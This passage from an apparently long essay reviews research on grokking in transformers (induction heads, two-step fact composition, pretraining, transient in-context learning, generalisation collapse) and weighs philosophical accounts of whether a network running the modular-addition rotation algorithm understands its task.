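Later experiments on small transformers support this. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network first guessed between the two labels in its prompt, then formed an induction circuit and became almost perfectly accurate. Cutting the direct link between its first-layer heads and its output at the end of training lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had contributed directly to the output earlier. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context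 Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer with 19 quantities and finds that the three that grow large are the ones that make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed slightly faster.

The model begins to compute which token followed the previous occurrence of the current one, which is good evidence of a change of algorithm. But it isn't grokking, because in large models the change comes 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training, long before the model could have memorised its training text.

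### Combining two facts

A closer parallel to grokking comes from a small transformer trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Michelle is the bridge between the two facts, but the prompt doesn't mention her.

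Their artificial world had 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which makes 40,000 single facts. The training set contained all of these and a large sample of two-step facts. By about step 14,000, an eight-layer transformer got over 99 per cent of its training examples right but had never scored above 9.2 per cent on unseen two-step facts. It took about 50 times as many steps to approach perfect accuracy on those.

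Wang and colleagues tested how the network reached its answers by swapping parts of its internal state between slightly different questions and checking whether the answer changed. Overwriting the state that held the bridge had very little effect on the answer when the delay began, but a large effect by the end. The network apparently linked the first entity and both relations directly to a memorised answer at first. Later it looked up the bridge in its lower layers and used it to look up the second fact in its upper layers.

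That is a change of algorithm, because the answer came to depend on an intermediate quantity that had barely affected it before. But only the second half of the procedure was new. The bridge could already be read from the middle of the network when the delay began, and its influence on the answer grew smoothly. The test was also weaker than the swaps described earlier, because it counted any change in the answer without checking that the new answer was the one the two-step procedure would give.

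Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to the two-step procedure needing less storage. If there are N single facts and the training set contains φ two-step facts for each, memorising everything means storing (1 + φ)N facts. The two-step procedure needs at most 2N, with one copy of each single fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. In the run described above, φ was 7.2, so memorising required at least four times as much storage. At φ = 18 it required at least nine times as much, and generalisation was no longer delayed, with the network reaching 96.7 per cent accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting its training set.

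Adding entities while keeping φ fixed made little difference to the gap between training and test accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this as a correction to Varma's idea of a critical dataset size, and argue that the mix of data matters instead. The two accounts seem compatible. In modular addition, the rule is equally complex however many examples there are. In Wang's task, the general procedure also has to store facts, so its complexity rises along with that of memorising.

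Wang and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the single facts out of every combination in the training set. The network learned these held-out facts individually but never combined them with each other, even after 2 million steps. Its upper layers store only facts that have served as a second step in training, so the held-out facts are missing from the layers that need them. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, it slowly learned to combine them. In another task, judging which of two entities is older, an ordinary transformer could also use held-out facts, because it could look up both ages in the same layers.

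He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute that grokking gives such networks a new way of reasoning. They measured how many training steps transformers with shared weights needed to combine unfamiliar facts. The networks fitted their training sets by about step 100,000, but their answers on unfamiliar facts settled only after a million steps. When the training set included combinations with each unfamiliar fact in both positions, those answers settled within 300,000 steps, and the bridge appeared in the middle layers just as it did after grokking. The researchers conclude that the network forms the two-step path early, for familiar facts, and connects other facts to it during the delay.

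If so, the late improvement extends an existing algorithm to more cases, which is closer to refinement. But their evidence is that the bridge can be read from the middle layers, and in Wang's network it could be read there before the answers depended on it. Both studies could also be right, because they measure different delays. Wang's concerns new combinations of familiar facts.

He, Zhang and colleagues also produced a grokking curve without the two-step path by adding training combinations that used the unfamiliar facts only as the second step. Accuracy rose late, as before, but the bridge did not appear in the middle layers. They then taught their networks 2,000 new facts. Networks with the two-step path could use a new fact as the first step almost at once, but not as the second. Networks that had grokked without the path memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

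### Why pretraining hides grokking

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from a large collection. Grokking would be hard to see there even if it were common. A model usually trains on each passage about once, so its loss on each new batch already measures how well it predicts unseen text. Training loss and test loss are therefore nearly the same measurement, and they can diverge only on text that the model has trained on repeatedly.

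Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls by 2. Its average loss falls by 0.0002, too little to notice on a curve with values of 2 or 3. If it learns a thousand such skills at scattered times, the average falls smoothly by 0.2, even though the model learned each one suddenly. Olsson and colleagues point out that even the effect of learning arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the loss curve. Induction heads do produce a visible bump, because repetition is so common in text.

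Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, therefore looked for delays in separate groups of examples. They used ten snapshots of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights whose layers are divided into "experts", only some of which process any given input. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. They then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. In the matched groups they show, accuracy on the questions rose well after loss on the passages had settled, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. This delayed rise came at different times for different groups, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

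After memorisation, similar passages increasingly passed through the same experts. The similarity of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy, with coefficients between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value. But Li and colleagues calculated the correlations only from snapshots at which accuracy was already rising, and any two quantities that drift steadily over a handful of snapshots will correlate strongly. Their definition of memorising is also unusual because, as they acknowledge, the loss on a passage can settle before the model has read it, which most researchers would call generalisation. The study shows that benchmark scores can improve after loss on related text has levelled off, but it does not identify an algorithm at either stage.

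Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues' study because it had no separate test set and each snapshot had to be fine-tuned before testing. Muckatira and colleagues trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They divided the pairs by whether the decisive phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text.

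For five points of grammar, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on sentence pairs containing phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the other pairs. Overall loss fell smoothly throughout. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences in a pair generally grew over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not an artefact of the 80 per cent threshold. In a few attention heads, a different set for each point of grammar, attention from the decisive word to the word it had to agree with also increased.

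Those shifts in attention could reflect a new procedure or a stronger version of an old one, and Muckatira and colleagues did not test which by removing the heads. A simpler possible explanation for the delay is that phrases found word for word in a sample of text tend to contain common words, which a model learns early. The researchers compared their split with 1,000 random ones of the same size, but this doesn't control for how common the words are. They also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if only after the model had begun to get that pair right. The results are therefore evidence that the score improved late, but only weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

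*Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) also reports grokking in language models that predict the next character. It links grokking to a rearrangement of circuits relative to the training examples, but this rearrangement is again not an identified algorithm.

### An artefact of small datasets?

These results could mean that grokking is an artefact of small datasets. In modular addition, more data shortened the delay and eventually removed it, and the delay also disappeared in Wang's network when two-step facts were plentiful. On this view, a network groks only if it has so few examples that memorising them is the quickest way to fit them. A model trained on billions of varied sentences couldn't memorise them, so it would have to learn general patterns from the start.

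This is probably right about the delay, at least for most of what a language model learns. But Nanda's networks learned to add by rotation with or without a delay, so the algorithm need not be an artefact too. A huge collection of text can also contain small datasets. It may mention an obscure person's relatives many times but rarely include a question that combines two of those facts. For such facts φ is low, and in Wang's experiments φ determined the delay, while the total amount of data made little difference. Developers who run short of text and repeat passages in training would also move closer to the conditions in which small networks grok. However, none of the pretraining studies follows a large model from memorised answers to an identified algorithm.

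### When the later strategy is less general

Some transformers learn a general method first and later lose it, the reverse of the order in the usual account of grokking. The method is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that this ability can fade with longer training while training loss continues to fall, even when it would be enough to solve the whole training task. Earlier experiments did not show this decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked.

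Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, identified what replaces in-context learning. They trained a two-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. Every prompt contained two labelled characters followed by one to identify, which always belonged to the same class as one of the two. The network could therefore either copy the label of the matching character in the prompt or recall the label from training.

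A test with switched labels distinguishes these strategies. Suppose the network learned during training that character X has label 24 and character Y has label 25. The prompt now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then ends with X as the query. A network that learns from the prompt outputs 25, and one that relies on memory outputs 24. Early in training, the network mostly followed the prompt. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and by the end the network always used the memorized label. But it still needed the prompt to include that label. Otherwise, it did little better than chance.

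The researchers traced the change to the first layer. They took copies of the network from different points in training and gave each one the finished network's second layer. This made almost no difference to the behavior of copies taken after the initial plateau. The second layer was copying a label from the prompt all along. In the first layer, heads that had carried information from the previous token switched to attending to the current position, which changed the label the second layer selected. The second layer, which both strategies used, also helped the first strategy develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given a finished network's second layer.

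This is a change of algorithm, because the network first chooses a label by matching two characters and later by using a stored link between a character and its label. The later method is less general, since it works only for links learned in training, while the early one works with labels the network has never associated with those characters.

Training favours whichever strategy gives the lower loss on the training data. Here the matching character in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made matching harder, whereas the remembered label never varied. When Singh and colleagues put the identical drawing in the prompt, in-context learning persisted, both in the small network and in a 12-layer transformer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for the rise and fall of in-context learning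 from a simplified model that chooses between two predictors, one using the prompt and one using the weights. Fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts produced similar in-context and in-weight behaviour.

### Generalisation that disappears

Longer training can also make a network generalise worse. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with unusually large starting weights and no weight decay. It fitted the training images by about step 100,000, and its accuracy on new images peaked around step 1 million. By step 10 million, accuracy on new images had fallen to about 50 per cent, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect.

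In Varma's ungrokking experiments, networks lost a rule after the researchers removed most of the training data. Prakash and Martin kept the data the same, so that can't be the cause here. Softmax collapse, the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues identified, can't be the cause either, because Prakash and Martin trained the network on squared error without softmax.

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) also report a similar decline in a transformer trained on modular addition. They describe both collapses as a return to chance. This is an exaggeration for the digit network, which still recognises half of the new images, whereas guessing among ten digits would be right only about 10 per cent of the time. The network has presumably kept part of what it learned.

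Their explanation involves what they call correlation traps. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and calculate how strongly the shuffled matrix amplifies different input patterns. Random matrix theory predicts an upper limit on this amplification for a matrix without extreme entries, and a trap is a pattern amplified far beyond that limit. The digit network had no traps until its accuracy collapsed, and then had an average of 7.5 in its first layer. The pattern that layer responded to most strongly also changed, from a smooth ring at peak accuracy to something like the digit 8, as if the layer had come to store a typical training image.

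The traps are a useful warning sign, but they don't explain the collapse on their own. When trained with weight decay, the digit network also developed traps, two in its first layer and one in its second, but its accuracy on new images fell only slightly. The traps also don't show which procedure the network used before or after. The picture of an 8 suggests a return to memorising, but the network could equally be using the old procedure, with a few oversized weights distorting its output. Prakash and Martin also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and suggest that the traps might harm performance unpredictably, but they did not test whether those models had lost any ability to generalise.

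## What it would mean for a network to understand its task

The sixth premise moves from running an algorithm to understanding a task. Some writers make this move with very little argument. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), for example, treats grokking and similar jumps as "phase transitions from mere memorisation to understanding", mainly because accuracy rises late and steeply. Whether that is right depends on what understanding is, and philosophers have given several answers that lead to different conclusions about the same network.

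Nanda's transformer is the best test case because nobody seriously disputes what it does. At epoch 1,400 it had fitted about 3,830 training sums and failed on most others. After epoch 14,000 it answered nearly all 12,769 sums by rotation. A printed table of every sum modulo 113 is a useful third case. Each answer takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, so the whole table fits into about 11 kilobytes.

### Getting new cases right

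On the simplest account, to understand a task is to succeed at it reliably, including on new cases. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites two philosophers who hold something like this view. Robert Brandom thinks a student of mathematics should practise the moves until they come reliably, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus thinks competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. If they are right, Nanda's network came to understand modular addition when its test accuracy rose, and grokking is a change in understanding simply because it is a change in competence.

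But the printed table never makes a mistake either, so anyone who denies that it understands addition must think understanding requires something besides performance.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why people usually look for understanding as well as competence. We often need to know whether someone will cope with unfamiliar problems, but we see only a small part of what they have done, mostly in routine conditions. Two doctors with the same record may handle a strange case differently. Asking them to explain a diagnosis is quicker than collecting years of results, and it can reveal a difference that their records don't show. On this view, understanding is a fact about how a mind is organised, and we look for it because it helps us predict competence, which is a fact about behaviour.

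For modular addition, a researcher can run the network on all 12,769 sums in moments, so there is no need to predict how it will do. Any remaining question about whether the network understands can't be about which sums it will get right.

A defender of the performance account could set harder tests, such as adding three numbers or changing the modulus. The table would fail them, but the network would too, because it accepts only two numbers and has learned only one modulus.

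### Block's table machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that performance is not enough. Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, but his argument applies just as well to understanding.

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster",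 because the programmers thought of every reply in advance and the intelligence it displays is theirs.

One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. By Block's rough estimate, an hour's conversation allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including ones too large to exist. The objection doesn't apply to modular addition, where the full lookup table takes only 11 kilobytes.

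Another objection is that the argument would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it. The table machine is different because somebody had to think of each joke before the machine could print it.

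This is a reason to treat the network's two stages differently. Early in training, most of its right answers repeated ones the researchers had supplied. Later it gave right answers to thousands of sums whose answers it had never been trained on, so Block's complaint against the table machine no longer applies to it.

The rotation algorithm escapes Block's objection to the table, but that doesn't make the network intelligent, because Block rules out one kind of processing without saying which kinds are good enough. He deliberately allows that Martians who behave as we do could be intelligent even if they process information quite differently. He writes that the table machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. Another of his examples suggests that a general procedure may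 not be enough. In it, a computer imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. The computer stores no replies and applies the same equations throughout, but Block still thinks, somewhat tentatively, that it is not intelligent.

### One principle for many facts

According to the account most favourable to the sixth premise, understanding a body of facts means bringing them under a few principles. Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1981) developed this account for scientific explanation. On Kitcher's version, science reuses the same patterns of reasoning, which reduces the number of separate facts we simply have to accept. Newton's laws, for instance, cover both cannonballs and planets. Daniel Wilkenfeld (2018) restated the idea in terms of compression, holding that a person understands something to the extent that they can produce useful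 information about it from a short description.

The usual way to make this precise measures everything in bits. A model M compresses some data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D),

where L(M) is the length of the model, L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, and L(D | M) is the length of whatever someone would still have to write down after using the model. Written out in full, the answers to Nanda's 3,830 training sums take about 26,000 bits. A learner that stores each answer separately saves nothing, and every further sum costs it another 6.82 bits. A short program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder might need a few hundred bits, and then there is nothing left to write down.

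Compression comes in degrees, so on this account understanding does too. A network that has learned only that order doesn't matter in addition needs 6,441 entries instead of 12,769 to cover the whole table, so it counts as understanding a little before it groks.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, applies an account of this kind directly to grokking. A system understands some property of a target, he proposes, if four things are true:

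- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Fixed conventions connect the terms of the model with the target.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Memorising is the limiting case in which the model grows with the amount of data and captures no regularity. Freeborn trained a two-layer transformer on 60 per cent of the sums modulo 113. It grokked, and the waves in its scores were concentrated at a few frequencies. He concludes that its answers are right "for the right kind of reason".

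He also borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified hypotheses, in which evidence for one part supports the others, and "monstrous" ones, which are collections of separate claims. While a network is memorising, its correct answer to 55 + 71 gives little reason to expect a correct answer to 20 + 14. Once it adds by rotation, the same procedure produces both answers, so success on one is evidence about the other.

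Understanding can't consist only of compression, though. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into three laws. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a stenographer could also shorten Brahe's records by writing them in shorthand. But shorthand exploits patterns in the notation, so it can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month, as Kepler's laws can. They conclude that understanding consists in having a model of how the parts of a domain are related. Such a model makes compression possible, and they call compression its "representational shadow".

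The experiments on grokking support them on this point. Nanda's network had as many weights at the end of training as at the start. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the weights simplified fastest only after test accuracy had risen. Sager's modified networks grokked while using nearly all their neurons. If understanding were the compression of a network's weights, it would mostly come after the network could do the task. But the network's answers start to depend on the structure of addition when it becomes able to do the task.

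Even this version has the odd implication that, if having the model is enough, the network understood modular addition before it could do it. Much of the rotation mechanism was in place while memorised answers still determined the network's outputs on unseen sums. Freeborn's fourth condition, that the system must be able to use the model, can be read as ruling this out, but the opposite reading is also defensible. A student who has grasped a method may still write down half-remembered answers in an exam, and people disagree about whether that student understood it.

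### Giving and following explanations

A stricter tradition ties understanding to explanation. In *Understanding Why* (2015), Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different. Stephen Grimm (2011) describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of something relate, which also lets a person deal with new and hypothetical cases.

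Nanda's network acquires one of these abilities. If the second number in 55 + 71 becomes 72, the summed angle on each circle moves one step and the network's answer becomes 14. But it can't follow an explanation, because it takes in only two numbers and an equals sign, and it can't give one, because it outputs only scores for 113 possible answers. It had the same limits at epoch 1,400. For Hills, then, grokking would give the network one ability that people who understand also have, but the network would still not understand why 55 + 71 leaves 13.

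Queloz and Beckmann reply that this confuses understanding with a sign of it. People explain things to pass a model on to others. Explaining is good evidence that they have the model, at least in humans, but a chess grandmaster can have an excellent sense of a position without being able to put it into words. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without calculating anything. He also mentions honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. The colony in effect averages many dances, which is geometry that no single bee could do.

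The reply succeeds against the view that all understanding must be explicit. It is less convincing about the network, because the grandmaster can also say which positions are alike, learn from a lost game and recognise a bad move. The honeybees are closer to the network, and many people would hesitate to say that a colony understands geometry.

Queloz and Beckmann also suggest why human understanding tends towards short principles that can be put into words. People have to demonstrate what they know to be trusted, and they have to teach it. A system trained only for accuracy faces neither demand, so they expect it to reach "opaque understanding", which predicts well but can't be communicated. The rotation algorithm is an exception. Training didn't require it to be teachable, yet Nanda and colleagues could write it down in a few lines of trigonometry once they found it.

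### Three tiers of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the fullest argument that grokking produces understanding. The two philosophers want to refute the view that language models only match surface patterns, like a vast version of Block's table. They start from the idea that understanding is a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what is connected.

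The first tier, conceptual understanding, consists of connecting different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature (a direction in a model's internal activity) that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model said, in addition to correlating with the topic.

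The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts, such as "Marie Curie was a physicist." Some of these facts change from moment to moment, like which player holds each square in the board game Othello. In 2022, researchers reported that Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of Othello moves, internally represented who held each square. When they altered this representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A 2025 study found similar board representations in larger models.

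The third tier, principled understanding, connects many facts through the rule behind them. For Beckmann and Queloz, a model reaches it when it stops relying on stored cases and runs a compact procedure that produces the right output for a whole class of inputs. An induction head doesn't qualify. It is a general procedure for continuing repeated text, but it doesn't reveal what a body of facts has in common. The rotation algorithm is their central example. They argue that it "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding", and they go through the conditions one by one:

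- It contains explanatory connections, namely the formulas for adding angles.
- Those connections are true.
- They unify all the sums under one principle.
- They let the network replace its stored sums with a single circuit.
- The network can draw correct conclusions about sums it has never seen, which shows grasp.
- Something like justification is present, because the circuit has a wide scope, applies consistently and reflects a preference for simplicity that comes from weight decay.

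The claims about truth and unification are hard to dispute. The claim about grasp assumes that right answers to new sums are enough, which Hills denies. The claim about justification is the weakest, because the preference for simplicity belongs to the training method, including the weight decay the researchers chose. Unlike a person who prefers simple theories, the finished network has no such preference to apply to the next theory.

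The tiers are also supposed to build on one another, but Nanda's network seems to reach the top tier with very little of the lower ones. Each number has only one symbol, so there are no different appearances of a number to connect, and the network doesn't track a changing world. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the summed angle is itself a concept in their sense, because the network represents 55 + 71 and 60 + 66 by the same angles even though the pairs look unrelated as symbols. That reply seems fair, but it means that the rotation algorithm produces the first tier instead of building on it.

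They claim only that the network's understanding is "crystallised", a term they adapt from psychology, because the circuit is frozen once training ends. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle for a new kind of problem, which the modular addition network can't do.

Second, Beckmann and Queloz call a large language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from pure recitation through rough shortcuts to principled circuits. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined one mechanism that put the sum near 92 with others that determined its last digit was 5. In another study, a model had a circuit for judging whether an argument was logically valid, but mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content often outweighed it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people differ in being able to notice a shortcut and overrule it in favour of a principle. They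 conclude that a principled circuit inside a large model doesn't justify the trust we would give a person who understood the same principle.

Because of these limits, the evidence for the third tier is clearest for the simplest tasks. In Nanda's network, one algorithm accounts for almost everything the network does. A large model may contain the same kind of circuit without that circuit determining its answer.

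### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator also runs a correct algorithm for addition, but hardly anyone would say that it understands arithmetic. This suggests that running a correct algorithm is not enough for understanding.

One reply is that engineers put the algorithm into the calculator, whereas the network learned its own from examples. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should affect what the finished network understands. Suppose someone copies the trained weights into a second, untrained machine. If understanding depended on how a machine got its algorithm, only the first would understand modular addition, even though both now work in exactly the same way. Block makes a similar point in his comparison with parents, since he thinks a machine's intelligence can be its own even if its makers put it there.

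A defender can instead accept that the calculator understands addition, in a thin sense. Freeborn's four conditions appear to allow this. The calculator's circuits track sums without storing them, fixed conventions connect its keys and display with numbers, and it derives the answer. Freeborn calls his account deliberately thin and doesn't offer it as an analysis of the ordinary word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann restrict their definition to a "cognitive system", which may exclude the calculator, but then the defender must show that a one-layer transformer is a cognitive system and a calculator isn't.

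The remaining option is to require more than a correct algorithm, such as flexibility or the ability to explain. That excludes both the calculator and the network. The sixth premise can therefore be true, but accepting it means that grokking only takes a network from the level of a printed table to the level of a calculator. That is a real change, but a much smaller one than the word "understanding" usually suggests.

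### Searle's objection

John Searle's objection applies to every program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can tell apart only by shape. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that carrying out a program, as he does in the room, can't by itself produce understanding.

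Block has a similar example, in which a person who knows only English memorises replies in Chinese. Block's example is an objection to stored answers, so it might not apply to a better method. Searle's objection would still apply, because his rule book can contain any method, including the rotation algorithm.

The standard reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it. He answers that he could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that a person who had memorized the book might contain a second mind that does understand, without knowing it. Neither side has persuaded the other. The example is also less vivid for a neural network, because there is no person inside it who can report that the symbols mean nothing to them.

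The worry about meaning can be stated for modular addition without the Chinese room. If every number is replaced by its double modulo 113, every sum stays correct. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26. The same is true of multiplying by any number from 1 to 112, so any symbol except the one for zero could stand for 1, and the complete addition table doesn't determine which one does. Since the table is all that training gives the network, nothing inside the network determines it either.

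One possible answer is that the structure is all there is to understand, as with multiplication modulo 97. Beckmann and Queloz cite another, that training selects a model's internal states for what they do, which gives those states a function and makes it possible for them to be wrong. Freeborn instead counts the conventions that link symbols with numbers as part of the system that understands. This settles what the symbols mean, but it relies on conventions that people supplied.

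The sixth premise doesn't depend much on which answer is best. The symbols had the same connection with numbers at epoch 1,400 as at epoch 14,000. Training had also selected the memorised associations for producing right answers, so they had functions too. If Searle is right, the network understood nothing at either time. His critics still need some other account of what improved, even if he is wrong.

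### Extending and questioning the rule

People who understand a rule can usually do more than apply it. Someone who understands addition on a clock face can subtract almost at once, by turning the other way. Sager's networks showed little sign of this ability. Those that used nearly all their neurons for addition learned subtraction no faster than networks trained from scratch, although both tasks could have used the same circles. Ordinary networks learned it faster, but largely because they had unused neurons.

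The network also cannot question its rule. In the closest case, Doshi's experiment with planted errors, networks under strong weight decay gave the true answer to sums that they had been trained to get wrong. A person who did this might have noticed that the examples conflicted with the rule, but the network did it because weight decay had removed the neurons that stored the exceptions. Weight decay would have removed those neurons even if the exceptions had been important.

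Understanding is often local. A child may understand addition before subtraction, and a calculating prodigy may never doubt a rule. This is why Beckmann and Queloz call the network's understanding "crystallised" rather than dropping the word "understanding". But the abilities the network lacks are among those we normally use to tell whether a child has understood a rule or has only learned to carry it out.

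### Who sees the principle?

The last objection is that the researchers, not the network, see the principle. Nanda and colleagues knew about Fourier analysis and recognised the formulas, whereas the network has only weights.

Beckmann and Queloz use a climate model to raise a version of this worry. An expert could pick out jet streams in the model's behaviour, but no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understands them. A pattern that an observer can extract from a network may likewise not be something the network itself represents. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT's internal board has a simple form and appears to mirror the layout of the real board, and that changing it changes the model's moves. The evidence for modular addition is at least as strong, since blocking the five key frequencies ruined the network's answers.

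Freeborn adds that the methods for reading a network are the researchers' tools, and that the network's model exists whether or not anyone reads it. He is not always consistent about this. In another of his examples, a network learns the surface of a ring doughnut, and he credits it with understanding that the surface has one hole. But a separate program extracts the surface and calculates the number of holes, and he describes that program both as part of the system that understands and as a tool of the investigator. Modular addition avoids this problem because the network produces the answer itself.

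So the waves are really in the network, but it doesn't follow that the network grasps the principle. Some of its internal states stand for angles and others for sums of angles, but none stands for the fact that adding angles always gives the right remainder. That fact explains why the weights work, much as the law of the lever explains why a pair of scales works. Beckmann and Queloz write that the model "discovered" that numbers on circles turn a two-step problem into a one-step one. Training did produce such a solution, but Nanda discovered that it is a solution and why it works.

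Whether this matters depends on the account of understanding. On the unification view, it is enough that one principle organises the network's answers, while on the explanation view the network must be able to use that principle as a reason.

### Understanding or competence

The accounts give these verdicts on whether each of the three cases understands modular addition:

| What understanding requires | Network at epoch 1,400 | Complete printed table | Network after epoch 14,000 |
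|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable right answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| An inner process unlike a stored table | Mostly no | No | Yes, but this may not be enough |
| One principle behind many facts | Very little | No | Yes |
| Following and giving explanations | No | No | No |
| Symbols that mean something to the system (Searle) | No | No | No |

Only the unification account treats grokking as a change in understanding beyond a change in competence. It distinguishes the finished network from the printed table, which answers just as well, and identifies what the network has that the table lacks. The network also comes to understand under the performance account, but that account equates understanding with competence, so it implies that the table understands too. Block's argument removes one reason to deny that the network understands, but it isn't sufficient reason to conclude that it does. For Hills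 and Searle, grokking changes only what the network can do.

According to the sixth premise, a network understands a task just by running the right algorithm. This is true if understanding means having many answers depend on one principle, but anyone who uses the word this way should be willing to apply it to calculators. Understanding in this sense also doesn't depend on how long a network takes to learn the algorithm, so Nanda's networks that learned rotation promptly, from larger training sets, would understand modular addition as well as the ones that grokked.

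## How researchers test for understanding in a trained network

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but researchers need something they can measure. They usually test the network for an ability that goes with understanding in people, such as handling new cases or learning a related task quickly. A network can have these abilities, or seem to, for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

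### New questions

The easiest test is to measure accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy rules out a network that has only memorized the training answers, but it can't distinguish between two networks that both get everything right. It is also a mild test in modular addition, because every number in the held-out sums has occurred many times in training. Testing a network on inputs unlike any in the training set reveals more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can respond differently to such inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned.

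Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, studied networks that had learned modular addition and other group operations. Every group has an identity, an element that leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The researchers left some elements out of training altogether, then tested whether the networks could combine them with the identity. A person can say that g + 0 = g without knowing anything about g, but none of the networks could do this reliably.

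A perfect rotation network would fail too, because training never sets the angle of a number that doesn't occur in the training data. To pass, the network would need a separate rule for zero, which would hardly lower the training loss. Kvinge and colleagues point out that zero, the identity, appears in very few examples. With a modulus of 113, it appears in 225 of the 12,769 sums, and the rotation algorithm gets those right anyway.

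They also tested whether the networks had learned that order doesn't matter in addition, by measuring how often a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a, right or wrong. A network can score highly without having learned this. At the very start of training, it gives the same wrong answer to almost everything, and a complete lookup table scores 100 per cent because all its answers are right. They therefore compared the score with how often a network gives the same answer to any two sums with equal totals, such as 55 + 71 and 60 + 66. Early in training, agreement between a + b and b + a fell less than agreement between sums with equal totals, and it recovered sooner, so the networks probably learned the symmetry partly by a separate mechanism. For numbers left out of training, agreement stayed above chance but never recovered from its early fall.

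### Equal outputs, disordered networks

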